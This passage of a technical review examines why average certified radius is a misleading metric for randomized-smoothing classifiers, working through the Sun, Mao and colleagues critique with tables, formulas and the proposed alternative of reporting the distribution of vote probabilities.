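The last increase in $p_A$ is less than a tenth the size of the second but adds three times as much radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that the radius grows by more than 1,000σ per unit of $p_A$ when $p_A$ is very close to 1. The rate is 2.5σ when $p_A$ is one half. They add that this doesn't make easy inputs easier to improve. In the bottom row of the table, for example, going from 0.99 to 0.999 means removing nine of every ten remaining errors.

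In an extreme case, one model certifies half of its inputs at a radius of 3.8σ, about the most that 100,000 votes allow, and none of the rest, while another certifies every input at 1.8σ. The first model has the higher ACR, 1.9σ against 1.8σ, although half of its inputs have no certified protection.

If attack lengths were spread evenly between zero and some limit above the largest radius, the ACR divided by that limit would be the expected share of inputs whose certificate covers the attack. The first model protects more inputs against attacks longer than 1.8σ. But a user who expects only shorter attacks gains nothing from a radius beyond 1.8σ, and can cap every radius at that value before averaging. The first model then scores 0.9σ and the second still scores 1.8σ.

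### A classifier that ignores its input

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always returns the same class can reach any ACR, given enough votes. With $K$ classes, the most common class contains at least $1/K$ of the test images. The constant classifier wins all $n$ votes on each of them, so its ACR is at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate. This grows without limit as $n$ increases. (The paper's formula for the required $n$ has a fraction upside down, but the proof works once that is corrected.)

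The constant classifier's ACR grows very slowly with the number of votes, so the theorem is not a practical problem on a dataset with many classes. With ten equally common classes, $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 votes per image, its ACR is 0.19. It would need more than $10^{29}$ votes per image to reach 0.562, the ACR of an ordinary noise-trained CIFAR-10 network.

With two classes the problem is real. Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that has $p_A = 0.9$ on every input, using two equally common classes, $\sigma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.001$:

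| ACR by number of votes | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant classifier | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
| $p_A = 0.9$ on every input | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of votes grows. Above 200 votes, the constant classifier has the higher ACR. Its ACR reaches 1.91 at 100,000 votes, while the other classifier's can never exceed 1.28. A ranking by ACR can therefore depend on how many votes the evaluator samples.

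### What happened to hard inputs as ACR rose

Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on smoothing from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of them changed the base model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on average certified radius (ACR) without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

They then compared five of the training methods with plain noise training. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the methods with higher ACR had more images with $p_A$ close to 1, but also more with $p_A$ close to 0. At $\sigma = 1$ on CIFAR-10, noise training labelled 51.5% of images correctly, while the five methods labelled only 39.5% to 45.7% correctly. At radius 2, however, noise training had a certified accuracy of 6.0%, compared with 16.6% to 19.3% for the five methods.

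Gradient measurements support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues measured how strongly each image would change the network's weights in a further training step, then divided the average for easy images ($p_A$ above one half) by the average for hard ones. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the ratio was 0.45 for noise training and 4.28 for CAT-RS, which uses different losses for easy and hard images and had the highest ACR of the existing methods. The three methods in between had ratios of 0.78 to 1.00, but their order by ratio doesn't match their order by ACR. These ratios are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures because they were measured on finished networks rather than throughout training.

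### Reaching a leading ACR by neglecting hard images

If ACR mostly rewards easy inputs, a method that openly concentrates on them should do well. Sun and colleagues tested this by making three changes to noise training on CIFAR-10:

1. After 60 or 70 of the 150 passes through the data, they permanently discard the training images that the network gets wrong on more than about half of the noisy copies. This leaves 91% of the images at $\sigma = 0.25$, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.
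2. They show the network the remaining images more often if their estimated radius is larger. The estimate uses 16 noisy copies, and an image with all 16 correct appears about 1.6 times as often as a hard one.
3. When the network already classifies a noisy copy correctly, they search for other noise of the same length that makes it fail, and train on that. Copies that it already gets wrong stay as they are.

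The full method had the highest ACR at all three noise levels:

| ACR on CIFAR-10 | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.534 |
| CAT-RS | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.815 |
| All three changes | 0.564 | 0.760 | 0.844 |

The method has a clear lead only at $\sigma = 1$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it averaged 0.561 over three training runs, level with CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved 85% to 97% of the best existing method's gain over noise training.

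The separate effects of the changes complicate the paper's account. The next table gives certified accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$ and includes a stronger noise-trained network than the one in Jeong and Shin's comparison.

| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% | 0.562 |
| Discarding and reweighting | 68.5% | 51.0% | 32.4% | 9.3% | 0.672 |
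| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 0.757 |
| All three changes | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% | 0.760 |

Discarding hard images and favoring easy ones barely lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 and raised it at every larger radius. This looks like a real improvement, perhaps because the network could not have learned the discarded images under so much noise. At $\sigma = 1$, where the method discards far more images, the same two changes lowered accuracy at radius 0 by 2.7 points. Reaching the leading ACR also requires the adversarial noise, which causes most of the accuracy loss at small radii.

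The paper calls for abandoning ACR altogether, but the experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that methods shouldn't be ranked by ACR alone, because a higher ACR can come with nine percentage points fewer correct predictions. A gain in ACR can still reflect a real improvement. Sun and colleagues themselves say that the field has made progress at large radii, and the ensembles of Horváth and colleagues raised both ACR and accuracy at radius 0.

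### The distribution of vote probabilities

Sun and colleagues propose reporting the empirical distribution of $p_A$ instead. The evaluator estimates $p_A$ for every test image from many votes, such as 100,000, and plots the share of images with $p_A$ at or above each value from 0.5 to 1.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows how the other summaries follow from this distribution. With unlimited votes, certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of images with $p_A$ above $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. The ACR is the average of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ over the whole test set, counting images with $p_A$ of one half or less as zero. At a single noise level, the distribution therefore contains the same information as the full curve of certified accuracy against radius, with a different horizontal axis.

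The distribution of $p_A$ over the test set lets users work out the certified accuracy they would get with fewer votes. Suppose a user can take only 100 votes per image, accepts an error rate of 1%, and wants a radius of 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. This requires a $p_A$ of about 0.81, compared with 0.69 for unlimited votes. In the network trained with all three changes, 31.6% of CIFAR-10 images reach 0.81, so that is the expected certified accuracy, down from 36.5% with 100,000 votes. The calculation needs no further runs of the network, and it also works in reverse, from a published curve to the distribution.

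One classifier is better than another at any number of votes if its share of images is higher at every $p_A$ from 0.5 to 1. By this standard, CAT-RS beats SmoothMix, an earlier method that trains on blends of clean and adversarial images, at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1. Many pairs of classifiers cannot be ranked this way. Noise training is always best for $p_A$ between 0.5 and about 0.65, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the method with the highest ACR is the worst below 0.75. The distribution shows this trade-off, but it does not solve the problem that led to ACR, which is how to rank classifiers whose curves cross.

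The distribution also leaves out the size of the margins, because $p_A$ depends only on their signs. It doesn't identify the hard images either. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well overall but never learns certain faces. Finding those faces requires a separate distribution for each person or group.

Distributions measured at different noise levels aren't directly comparable either. A $p_A$ of 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.32 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 1.28 at $\sigma = 1$, and a lower noise level usually raises $p_A$. For comparisons at a fixed number of votes, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. This suits a user who has one radius in mind, but no single classifier achieves the whole curve, because the figures at small and large radii come from different classifiers.

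### What later papers report

Three of the four critics dropped ACR in their next paper on smoothing, Dual Randomized Smoothing (Sun et al.), which reports certified accuracy at each radius and the full curves. The paper also uses the network from the ACR experiment as its specialist for large radii, which confirms that the network is useful there.

Others still report ACR next to certified accuracy. Hedayatnia and colleagues defend ACR as a measure of overall robustness across the test set, while certified accuracy describes particular radii. Their best result on handwritten digits, an ACR of 2.886 at $\sigma = 1$, shows a limit of that argument. With their 10,000 votes, no radius can exceed 3.20, so the score is 90% of the maximum and is a poor guide to differences between digits. Certified accuracy at individual radii is more informative. One version of their method certifies 92.0% of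 digits at radius 1.25, compared with 88.3% for SmoothMix, but only 94.6% at radius 0.25, compared with 99.0%.

The case for ACR is better when the classifier stays the same and only the number of votes changes. Seferis and colleagues use it this way for LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. They add noise to the image, and a second model judges each answer harmful or harmless, which turns the answers into votes. If few inputs have a $p_A$ between 0.5 and 0.7, their formula predicts that $n$ votes give a share of about

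$$1 - \frac{1.64\,z}{\sqrt n}$$

of the ACR with unlimited votes, where $z$ is 3.29 for an error rate of 0.001. The predicted ACR with 100 votes is 49% of that with 10,000, and they measured about 50%. Certified accuracy, averaged over radii, fell by only about 15%.

Tables of certified accuracy at preset radii are now common, but they need checking too. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 8.52% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2 with $\sigma = 0.25$. Certifying that radius, which is $8\sigma$, would take about $10^{16}$ unanimous votes per image, so the figure can't come from an ordinary vote count.

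A single radius can also hide as much as an average. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, train a network to predict the vote probability from one run on the clean image, then subtract a safety allowance. Besides certified accuracy, they report the share of borderline inputs, those with a lower bound on $p_A$ between 0.5 and 0.75. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, with a permitted error rate of 25% instead of the usual 0.1%, they obtained these results:

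| Method | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | Borderline inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | 70.9% | 17.0% |
| Park and colleagues | 70.3% | 16.1% |
| Earlier prediction method | 72.8% | 67.6% |

The earlier prediction method looks best at radius 0, but two thirds of its inputs have a certified radius below 0.17.
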